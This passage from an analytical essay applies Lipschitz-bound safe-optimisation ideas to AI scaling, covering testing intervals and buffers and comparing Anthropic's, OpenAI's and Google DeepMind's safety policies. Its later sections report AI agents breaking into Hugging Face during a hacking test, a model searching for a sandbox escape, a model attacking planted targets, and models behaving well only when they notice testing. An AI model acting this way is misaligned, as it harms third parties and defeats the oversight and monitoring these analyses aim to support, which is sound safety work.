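| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 1.96 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.43 | 55.4 | 1.3 |

The bound failed four times in seven tests, at GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3. It then held for the next nine records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

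The failure at GPT-4 Turbo means little, because the only earlier slope came from a year in which the record hardly moved. The failure at o1-mini is more serious, because every earlier slope came from models without the new reasoning techniques and so gave no indication of what those techniques would add. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

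The constant that held from o3 onwards, 55 points a year, is about four times that trend. At 55 points a year, progress would use up a margin of 5 index points in 33 days, compared with 130 days at the trend rate.

A bound that allows for jumps fits the same records more tightly. If the record may rise by 14 points a year plus a jump of 3.5 points, every rise from one record to the next is within the limit. Over 90 days this bound allows about 7 points, half of what the 55-point constant allows. But both numbers were chosen in hindsight, and nobody looking at the slopes of June 2024 would have had a reason to choose 3.5.

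### Noise and revised scores

The uncertainty in the scores is larger than the differences that set *L*. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 Turbo runs from 123.0 to 128.8, and the one for GPT-4o from 124.2 to 130.7. If the true scores were at the far ends, 123.0 and 130.7, the slope would be 0.23 points per day, and the bound would have allowed a change of 19 points over the 84 days to o1-mini. That extreme is unlikely, partly because the scores of models tested on the same benchmarks probably share some measurement error. Still, a 1.2-point difference between two scores with intervals about 6 points wide is a weak basis for a slope.

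The failure at o1-mini holds even at the low end of its score's interval, but only barely, since that end is 132.97 and the bound allowed 132.94. The failure at o3 may be mostly noise, since its interval overlaps Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Over 16 days, an error of one point adds 23 points a year to the slope, so short gaps between releases can produce constants that are far too high.

The scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all of them jointly, so new models and new benchmark results can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed. Between an earlier edition of the index and the September one, Meta's Muse Spark fell from 154.6 to 152.6, a bigger change than the 1.19 points that set *L* in the example. Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier edition and slightly ahead in the September one, which made its score a record.

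A developer should therefore take all its slopes from one edition and recalculate *L* whenever the scores change. For the same reason, the test in the table is partly artificial. Nobody could have used these exact scores in September 2024, because GPT-5, one of the two models that anchor the index's scale, was released in August 2025.

The slope is also infinite when two models with different scores come out on the same day, as GPT-5.5 (158.7) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) did from OpenAI. Counting only the best model of each day removes the infinite slope, but the record still stays flat between releases and jumps on release days. The constants in the table therefore limit the rise from one release to the next rather than from one day to the next.

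### Why the steepest slope is usually too low

Noise can make an observed slope too steep. But even with exact scores, the steepest observed slope is only a lower limit on the true constant. If the 6.6-point gain to o1-mini had all come in the last 12 of the 84 days, the slope over those 12 days would have been 200 points a year, not 29.

A short record also makes it likely that the steepest slope is still to come. There were four slopes before o1-mini. If all the slopes came from one unchanging process, in random order, the fifth would have a one in five chance of being the steepest so far. After 17 slopes, the chance that the next one exceeds the bound falls to one in 18. But new slopes arrive slowly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical model held it for about seven weeks.

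Epoch AI estimates that the leading models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so the real chance of a break was probably higher than one in five.

Estimates of the norm that SafeOpt needs have the same bias. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) estimated the norm of known functions from more and more samples, and the estimates approached the true value from below. They concluded that an algorithm using the estimate directly would be too optimistic and might try something unsafe.

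The usual remedy is to multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. The slope to o1-mini was 2.3 times the steepest before it, and the slope to o3 was 1.9 times the steepest before that. A factor of 2.5 would have covered both, but it would also have cut every permitted step by 60 per cent. Two cases are little evidence for any particular factor, and a larger change in training methods could increase the slope by more than the factor allows.

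### Multiplying along a chain

A developer may have no past slopes at all for the output it cares about, especially if that output is hazard. It can then bound hazard in several links. If a change in compute can lower loss by only so much, a change in loss can raise the task score by only so much, and a change in the score can raise hazard by only so much, then

rise in hazard ≤ L_hazard · L_score · L_loss · Δ

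where Δ is the step in compute. The units of loss and score cancel, which leaves hazard per tenfold increase in compute.

In an invented example, hazard is expected damage per year on a log₁₀ scale, so a rise of 1 means ten times the damage. Loss falls by at most 0.25 nats per tenfold increase in compute, the score rises by at most 120 points per nat, and hazard rises by at most 0.05 per point. The product is 0.25 × 120 × 0.05 = 1.5, so ten times the compute could multiply the expected damage by about 32. If the danger level is ten times the present hazard, the margin is 1 and the permitted step is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 in log₁₀ compute, or 4.6 times the compute.

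This is usually much too conservative, because the product combines the steepest slope of every link, and the links may not all be steepest at the same scale. The next table gives invented slopes for three successive tenfold increases in compute.

| | First increase | Second increase | Third increase | Steepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss (nats) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Rise in score per nat (points) | 20 | 120 | 50 | 120 |
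| Rise in hazard per point | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rise in hazard (product of the column) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

Hazard never rises by more than 0.48 per tenfold increase in compute, less than a third of the 1.5 in the last column. With a constant of 0.48, the developer could use 120 times the compute instead of 4.6 times. To justify that constant, it would need to know the slope of every link at scales where it has not yet trained a model.

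The chain also assumes that each quantity depends only on the one before it. But changing the training data can raise the score at the same loss. Opening a model to ten times as many users can raise expected damage by about 1 on the log scale even if the score stays the same, and that increase would use up the whole margin. The developer has to hold such conditions fixed or add a separate term for each.

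The link from score to hazard is the weakest because developers can measure loss on many small models and task scores on every finished one, but they have to estimate hazard. The estimates that Murray and colleagues collected could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the last constant in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the product would be 15 and the developer could add only 17 per cent more compute. If the loss constant were off by a factor of two, the developer could still double compute.

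Certainty shrinks along the chain as well, to about 86 per cent for three independent constants that are each 95 per cent certain.

It therefore helps to leave out any link the developer can bypass. When measured directly, the score in the example never rises by more than 24 points per tenfold increase in compute, while multiplying the first two constants gives a limit of 30. Hazard can't be measured directly in this way, but the chain at least separates a number that people have to judge from numbers they can measure.

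### Judgement and theory

Engineers sometimes choose *L* by judgement, and in one case this worked on a real machine. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car drove laps of a closed track, at about 55 kilometres an hour on the straights, and an algorithm used the measurements to pick new controller settings. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On one straight, the researchers also fed the controller a false sideways error of 1 metre, as a gust of wind might cause, and the car then had to keep its rate of turn below 0.2 radians per second.

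Menn and colleagues took the constants from expert knowledge and simulations. They rescaled each setting to run from 0 to 1. They used an *L* of 4 for the limit on distance from the path when tuning one setting, and 10 when tuning three at once. The car never broke either limit in 15 trials with one setting and 13 with three. The first series improved the controller's performance by 70 per cent, and the second by a further 28 per cent from its own starting point.

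These results show that the constants were high enough for the settings the algorithm tried, but not that they were right. Menn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such an assumption. They ask instead that people who know the machine be able to judge whether it is realistic, and that judgment is easier to make about a limit on slope than about a norm.

The engineers had a simulator and long experience with controllers of this kind. For a large AI model, the nearest thing to a simulator is a series of small models. A developer can train many of these at closely spaced levels of compute, using the data and methods planned for the large model, and look for the steepest slope. Even for cars, simulation always differs from reality, and the gap is probably wider here because some abilities may not appear in small models at all.

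Theory can derive one constant from another, such as the constant for a whole task from the constant for a single step, but someone still has to supply the single-step constant.

An expert can also state the constant directly, and the developer can check the expert's track record. Before each new model, the expert names a rise that they are 95 per cent sure the model will not exceed. A well-calibrated expert should be wrong about once in 20 forecasts. Even an expert with no misses in 20 forecasts could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Collecting 20 forecasts would take nearly three years at the recent pace of about seven new records a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

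### Trials that already have to be safe

All of these methods face a circularity that Fiedler and colleagues point out for SafeOpt, because the user needs *L* to tell which trials are safe but has to run safe trials to estimate *L*. The difficulty is greatest where the function is steep, because trials there reveal the most about *L*. Other fields have methods for estimating *L* from data, but Fiedler and colleagues consider them unsuitable where a single bad trial is unacceptable. The user also cannot experiment with different values of *L*, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

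Users of SafeOpt faced a similar difficulty in setting the range of uncertainty, which is the best estimate plus or minus β standard deviations. To keep the safety guarantee, they would have to calculate β from the noise, the results so far and a limit on the function's norm. They got around this by setting β to a number such as 2, 3 or 4, but lost the guarantee.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a β of 2 on 100 functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. In 27 per cent of the data sets, the true function left its supposed range somewhere, and the rate varied widely between functions. With the same β, SafeOpt was unsafe in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, and in 4 per cent of runs on average over all the functions. Fiedler and colleagues do not dispute that SafeOpt has worked well in real applications, but a rule of thumb that has succeeded many times can still fail often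 on the next problem.

Calculating β properly would restore the guarantee, but it requires the norm limit, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from what is realistically known about a practical problem. Their simpler algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), therefore relies only on *L* and the error limit for safety. It still uses the statistical model to choose which safe option to try next, so a bad model can slow the search without making it unsafe. In their tests, LoSBO never tried anything unsafe and failed to start in 0.02 per cent of runs. It also found better options on average than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

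However, they had calculated *L* by examining each entire test function and adding 10 per cent, which is possible only when the function is already known. The tests show the value of a correct *L*, but not how to find one.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) tackles that problem for the norm, by estimating it from the trials as they come in:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that pass close to all the results so far and vary freely elsewhere.
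2. It calculates the norm of each function.
3. It discards a few of the largest norms, as many as the chosen confidence level permits, and uses the largest one left. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only make the result more cautious.

With more results, the random functions can vary less, so the estimate becomes tighter. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two, while the settings allowed for about 20. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum's controller over 30 trials, all of them safe.

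The guarantee depends on treating the unknown function's norm as another draw from the process that produced the random functions' norms. The paper acknowledges that nobody has access to the process by which nature produces functions, so this assumption amounts to a prior belief. Instead of guessing the norm, the user has to assume that the real function resembles the random ones. If the real function rises sharply in a way the random ones rarely do, the estimated norm can be too low.

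The algorithm also estimates the norm separately in small regions around the options already tried, because functions tend to be roughest where they are unsafe. The paper's example is a system that multiplies its distance from balance by a fixed number *a* at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to almost nothing if *a* is 0.9999 but grows 22,000-fold if *a* is 1.0001. An engineer can stay on the safe side of such a boundary and never need to know how steep the other side is. An AI developer whose models are approaching the danger level is in a worse position, because slopes measured far below that level may be much gentler than the ones ahead.

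### What carries over to AI training

The car in the steering experiment was the same car on every lap, whereas an AI developer trains far fewer models and may be moving to a different function with each one. Let *f* be the function for the old method and *g* the one for the new method, and let the developer move from compute *x* to *x′*. The rise in output splits into two parts:

g(x′) − f(x) = [g(x′) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)] ≤ L · Δ + D

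Here *D* is the most that the new method could add at the old level of compute. The developer has to subtract *D* from the margin, just as it would subtract the size of a possible jump.

Past slopes mix the two parts, so a developer has to compare the methods directly to find *D*. This takes little compute on small models, but the result may be too low for a large one, as it would have been for the change from LSTMs to transformers.

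LoSBO's separation of safety from search is easier to copy. A developer can use scaling laws and benchmark forecasts to decide which model is worth training, without using them to calculate the largest permitted step. A bad forecast then wastes money but doesn't increase the largest permitted step.

A developer can also train models far below the danger level, which is safe whatever *L* is. The slopes measured there may not apply near the danger level, however, and the developer can measure slopes near that level only by training models whose safety depends on *L*. It can reduce the risk by taking shorter steps than its best estimate of *L* permits. Suppose the margin is 20 points and the estimated *L* is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. The estimate permits a step of 1.0, which is a tenfold increase. With a safety factor of 2.5, the developer instead takes a step of 0.4, or about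 2.5 times the compute, and expects the score to rise by at most 8 points.

If the score rises by 14, the slope was 35 and the estimate was too low, but 6 points of margin remain. At that slope, the full step would have taken the model 15 points past the danger level. With *L* raised to 35 and the same safety factor, the next step is 0.07, or about 17 per cent more compute.

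## From the bound to a testing interval

A *testing interval* is the largest increase in input that a developer allows between one full round of tests and the next. The step rule supplies one directly. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on a hacking test, the developer regards 50 per cent as dangerous, the test may understate the true score by up to 5 points, and *L* is 40 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. (All four numbers are invented.) Then

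Δ ≤ (50 − 20 − 5) / 40 = 0.625

on a log₁₀ scale. Since 10^0.625 is about 4.2, the developer may go up to 4.2 times the effective compute before it has to run the full tests again.

If *L* is 80 instead of 40, the step falls to 0.3125, or about 2.1 times the compute. The error allowance has a smaller effect here. If *L* is 40 and the possible error is 10 points, compute can increase by a factor of 3.2.

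### Why a fixed interval needs an alarm level

The interval shrinks as the score approaches the danger level, even if *L* is set too high. In the next table, the score actually rises by 20 points per tenfold increase, half the rate the developer assumes, and the developer always takes the full permitted step.

| Round of tests | Score (%) | Margin after error (points) | Permitted step | Compute |
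|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 0.625 | 4.2× |
| 2 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 0.313 | 2.1× |
| 3 | 38.8 | 6.3 | 0.156 | 1.4× |
| 4 | 41.9 | 3.1 | 0.078 | 1.2× |

The steps can never total more than 1.25 orders of magnitude, or about 18 times the original compute. At that point the score is 45 per cent and the error allowance takes up the rest.

Companies have usually preferred a fixed interval, which is easier to plan around. But a fourfold step that was safe in round 1 could add 24 points in round 2, when only 12.5 are left. A fixed interval therefore needs an alarm level, a score above which the developer may no longer take the full step without stronger safeguards. For a fourfold interval, with the other numbers unchanged, the alarm level is

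50 − 5 − 40 · log₁₀ 4 ≈ 21 per cent

The gap between the alarm level and the danger level is a *buffer*. A developer can state it in points of score or as a multiple of compute, but needs *L* to convert one into the other.

### Reading company rules in reverse

A developer can also divide a given margin by the log₁₀ of a given interval to find the steepest slope at which a full step is still safe.

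| Interval | Step | Steepest slope that is safe with a 25-point margin | Margin needed if *L* is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 83 points per tenfold increase | 12 points |
| 4× | 0.60 | 42 points per tenfold increase | 24 points |
| 6× | 0.78 | 32 points per tenfold increase | 31 points |

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework (2023) used the twofold interval, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used the fourfold one, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) used the sixfold one. The slopes are only an illustration. The 25-point margin is invented, and the companies did not use this calculation to arrive at their intervals.

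With the same margin, OpenAI's draft would have remained safe on a curve more than twice as steep as Google DeepMind's rule could handle. That doesn't make Google DeepMind's rule more reckless, because a policy's caution depends on its alarm level as well as its testing interval. At an *L* of 40, a company that tests every sixfold increase and sets its alarms early enough to leave 31 points is as safe as one that tests every twofold increase and leaves 12 points.

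### Anthropic's interval and buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), version 1.0, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The policy noted that Anthropic could overshoot a capability level it meant to stop short of, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. Anthropic therefore designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the actual level of concern.

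The buffer is larger than the interval so that training can continue while the tests run. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one round. By the next round, effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the buffer runs out. With the invented numbers above, the trigger would have to be about 14 per cent. A fourfold increase could bring the score to 38 per cent, and the remaining factor of 1.5 could bring it to 45 per cent, which reaches the danger level once the error allowance is added.

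For autonomous abilities, the output was the share of tasks a model passed. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. The trigger was passing half of the tasks. The one-in-ten rule makes the test sensitive, because a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts has an even chance of passing a given task. But with five tasks, one extra pass moves the score by 20 percentage points. Anthropic called the 50 per cent mark conservative but gave no measurements showing that it was a factor of six below the danger.

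According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three months to six, because the shorter period had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the company judged the science of evaluations too immature to set the buffer's size with confidence. Anthropic's teams would instead informally estimate how further training and research would change the results.

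Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the fourfold rule. Anthropic first ran a quick preliminary assessment. The policy required comprehensive tests if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last comprehensively tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no metric for such improvements.

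Capability could rise by more than the 25-point margin before either trigger fires. Suppose a developer has increased effective compute 3.9-fold and accumulated five months of better post-training. At 40 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute could have added 24 points, and if post-training adds another 10, the total is 34. A developer could prevent this by adding the fractions of each interval it has used up and testing when their sum reaches one. In this example the fractions are 0.98 for compute and 0.83 for time, which add up to 1.81, so the developer should have tested long before.

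Anthropic also changed the way it measured the input. In version 1.0, it planned to estimate effective compute from measures such as loss on a set of test data. By version 2.2, it planned to use a weighted mix of data relevant to the dangers, such as coding and science, which brings the input closer to the output. A jump in coding like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which came with less than a fourfold increase in effective compute, would probably count as a longer step on the newer measure. The rule could not set the size of a run in advance, because no input measured by performance can, but Anthropic planned to track the measure during pre-training so it could stop partway.

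A footnote in version 2.2 covers the shrinking step. If a model tested just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The step rule would require this limit and set its size, while Anthropic left both decisions to the officer.

### From compute to calendar time

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, does not set a testing interval in effective compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and Anthropic's judgement of the remaining risk. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly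 greater risks of certain kinds.

The input for the regular reports is now time, and the output is closer to hazard than to a task score. If the output were still a score with a 25-point margin, a three-month interval would be safe if the score rose by up to 100 points a year, and a six-month interval if it rose by up to 50. The increase in effective compute over such an interval depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute increases ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute would increase 81-fold in a year, because two years' growth would happen in one.

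| Growth in effective compute per year | In three months | In six months | Steepest safe slope over six months, with a 25-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 1.7× | 3× | 52 points per tenfold increase |
| 81× | 3× | 9× | 26 points per tenfold increase |

In this example, a report every six months is slightly more frequent than the old fourfold rule would require at the ordinary pace, but much less frequent than it would require at the doubled pace. The doubled pace also leaves less time for testing. Under the 2023 buffer, the spare factor of 1.5 would last about 67 days at ninefold growth and 34 days at 81-fold growth. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive round of testing and decide within about a month, which would take up nearly all of the 34 days.

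Anthropic watches for such an acceleration. One of its thresholds for automated research is a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling. For a developer whose input is calendar time, this threshold is a check on the constant, because if capability grows twice as fast, the old limit per year is probably too low.

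The check has weaknesses. If Anthropic waited to see a full year at the doubled rate, an 81-fold increase would have happened by then. The threshold therefore gives useful warning only if staff can spot the acceleration early or predict it, which the wording permits. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026 to clarify that progress at a constant or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI. It admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

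### OpenAI and Google DeepMind drop their multiples

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, version 2 and version 3.0 respectively, no longer include OpenAI's twofold interval or Google DeepMind's sixfold one. The research organisation METR compared those editions with ten other companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counts both among the nine policies that address how often to test.

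The later editions put more weight on the output. OpenAI defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels in each area of risk. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route.

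| Rule | Input and interval | Output | Constant implied by a 25-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | Effective compute, 2× | Tests in each area of risk | 83 points per tenfold increase |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute, 4×, and every three months | Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the share of autonomy tasks passed | 42 points per tenfold increase, and 100 a year |
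| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute, 6× | Tests for critical capability levels | 32 points per tenfold increase |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Effective compute, 4×, or six months of post-training | Distance below capability thresholds | 42 points per tenfold increase, or 50 a year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Time, three to six months | Overall risk, as judged in a report | 50 to 100 points a year |
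| OpenAI, version 2 | No fixed multiple | High and Critical levels | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No fixed multiple | Critical capability levels | None |

### The case for judgement

All three companies started with a multiple of effective compute and later dropped it. Anthropic has explained its reasons most fully, and several of them are good. A number that nobody can support with evidence gives people false confidence, and an *L* estimated from past models can easily be too low. The best tests also change quickly. Anthropic found that tests written into the policy could miss new risks or trigger far below the level of real concern, and that having the board approve each new test in advance was impractical. A fixed schedule can also take up staff time needed to improve the tests, as the three-month rule did.

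Judgement can also account for factors that a multiple of compute leaves out. A developer that has just adopted a new training method, or whose model is just short of a threshold, has good reason to test early, but a fixed fourfold rule sets the same interval in these cases as in any other.

But dropping the number does not remove the smoothness assumption. When executives decide that a model is "sufficiently far" below a threshold to continue training, they assume that the next model will not cover the remaining distance. They have an *L* in mind, or at least a range, but nobody can test a bound whose *L* is unstated. Outsiders who can see a company's records can check whether it tested after a fourfold increase, but not whether it tested often enough by its own private standard. The people making that judgement also work for a company that loses money when training stops. Anthropic recognises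 part of this problem in version 3.4, where it notes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and favours having third parties decide whether an argument is adequate.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy suggests a workable compromise. It set a fourfold increase as the default, and the officer could order tests sooner or shorten the next step. If judgement can only lower the number, the policy keeps most of the flexibility and still gives outsiders something to check. The number only has to be low enough that exceeding it would be plainly unwise.

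### OpenAI's held training run

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI postponed a large training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. In terms of the step rule, OpenAI's uncertainty *e* had grown until *y₀* + *e* reached *T*, so the permitted step was zero.

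OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Separately, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. In the meantime, it would use smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how models behave, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that models act as intended and accept human oversight. Other research and product work continued during the hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

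Using small runs as evidence about a large one requires assuming that the model's tendency to take harmful or unauthorised actions cannot get much worse as reinforcement learning scales up from the largest small run to the held one. This smoothness assumption mainly concerns that tendency, along with how well the safeguards catch such actions, and not the model's score on a capability test. OpenAI published neither a smoothness constant nor the relative sizes of the runs.

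In an example with invented numbers, tests on the smaller runs show that unauthorised actions happen in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and OpenAI would accept 1 in 100, so the margin is 1 on a log₁₀ scale. To stay within that limit, the rate can rise by at most a factor of ten if the held run uses ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as the small ones. If it uses a hundred times as much, the rate can rise by at most a factor of about 3 for each tenfold increase in compute. Smaller runs are therefore cheaper but require a stronger smoothness assumption.

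There are reasons to doubt even a modest version of this claim. Some failures develop only in long runs, as OpenAI had found a month earlier when a model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the training recipe that did better in small trials sometimes did worse at scale. A more capable model may also be better at noticing that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, so its measured tendency could improve with scale while its real tendency got worse. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that this awareness limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere.

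Results for Astra show how much a tendency can change between two models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation built from the hardest tasks in the hacking test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. A one-sided bound allows such a fall. But Astra was also better at hacking, which suggests that the improvement came from changes in training rather than scale. If so, another change in training could make the tendency suddenly worse.

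OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It said it did so because new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. It did not report what the smaller runs had shown about the large one, so outsiders can't tell how much those results affected the decision.

The new safeguards reduce how much OpenAI has to rely on smoothness. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the likely breach is serious and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. For dangers the detectors can recognise,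 monitoring shortens the testing interval from months to about an hour. But an agent can do a lot in an hour and the detectors can miss things, so monitoring limits the damage if the bound fails but can't replace the bound.

### Recognising a failed bound

A developer who waits for proof that a bound has failed will usually wait too long. In the earlier example, the model scored 20 per cent and the developer was allowed a 4.2-fold step. If *L* is right, the next model's true score is at most 50 per cent. If the test can overstate a score by 5 points as well as understate it, only a result above 55 per cent would prove the bound false, and a model with that result is certainly past the danger level.

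The developer therefore has to act on weaker evidence, and it can get some by testing partway through the run. Suppose it pauses at twice the original effective compute. The bound allows a rise of 12 points by then, to 32 per cent, but the checkpoint scores 38, a slope of 60 points per tenfold increase. Measurement error could explain the excess, since the true rise might be as small as 8 points, but the developer should stop anyway and repeat the test.

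If the second test confirms the first result, the developer has to raise the constant *L*. The margin is now 50 − 38 − 5 = 7 points, and with an *L* of 60 the developer may increase compute by another 31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the old *L*. Repeating the test enough times to reduce the possible error from 5 points to 2 would widen the margin to 10 points and raise the permitted increase to 47 per cent, at far less cost than another training run.

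A higher constant does not repair every failure.

| Sign | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises faster than *L* allows | The constant is too low | Stop, retest and calculate a shorter step |
| Two models with equal inputs differ by more than the measurement error | The input leaves out something that changed | Hold that factor fixed, or count it as an input |
| Users get much more out of a released model than the testers did | The error allowance is too small, or elicitation has improved | Retest with the new methods and recalculate the margin |
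| The score is near its maximum, or stays flat while incidents increase | The output no longer tracks the danger | Choose a new test and rescore earlier models |
| The next step is complete before the test results are in | Training is outrunning the tests | Pause training until the results arrive |

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score can't rise any further, so a bound on it can never fail again and no longer gives any information about the next model. OpenAI was also concerned that the test's material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better on that version than GPT-5.6 Sol.

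Anthropic planned for some of these failures in 2023. If a released model turned out to be capable of passing the threshold when tests had shown otherwise, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If a model had already passed the danger level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. It would then investigate the cause and change the policy, for example by testing more often. Anthropic also suggested that higher levels of danger might call for tests at every twofold increase.

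The same plan allowed for false alarms. If an analysis showed that a test had triggered too early, Anthropic could write new tests, but it had to complete its formal policy-change process, including board approval, before training could continue. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that has just halted an expensive run has an incentive to find fault with the test. For the same reason, the developer should be able to raise *L* at once but lower it only after new results and an outside review.

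If the developer changes the input or the output, it has to start again. A constant of 40 points per tenfold increase on the old hacking test does not apply to a new one, even if both tests measure the same skill. The developer has to rescore earlier models and choose a new seed from among them. It needs scores from at least two models to calculate the slope that a step is based on.
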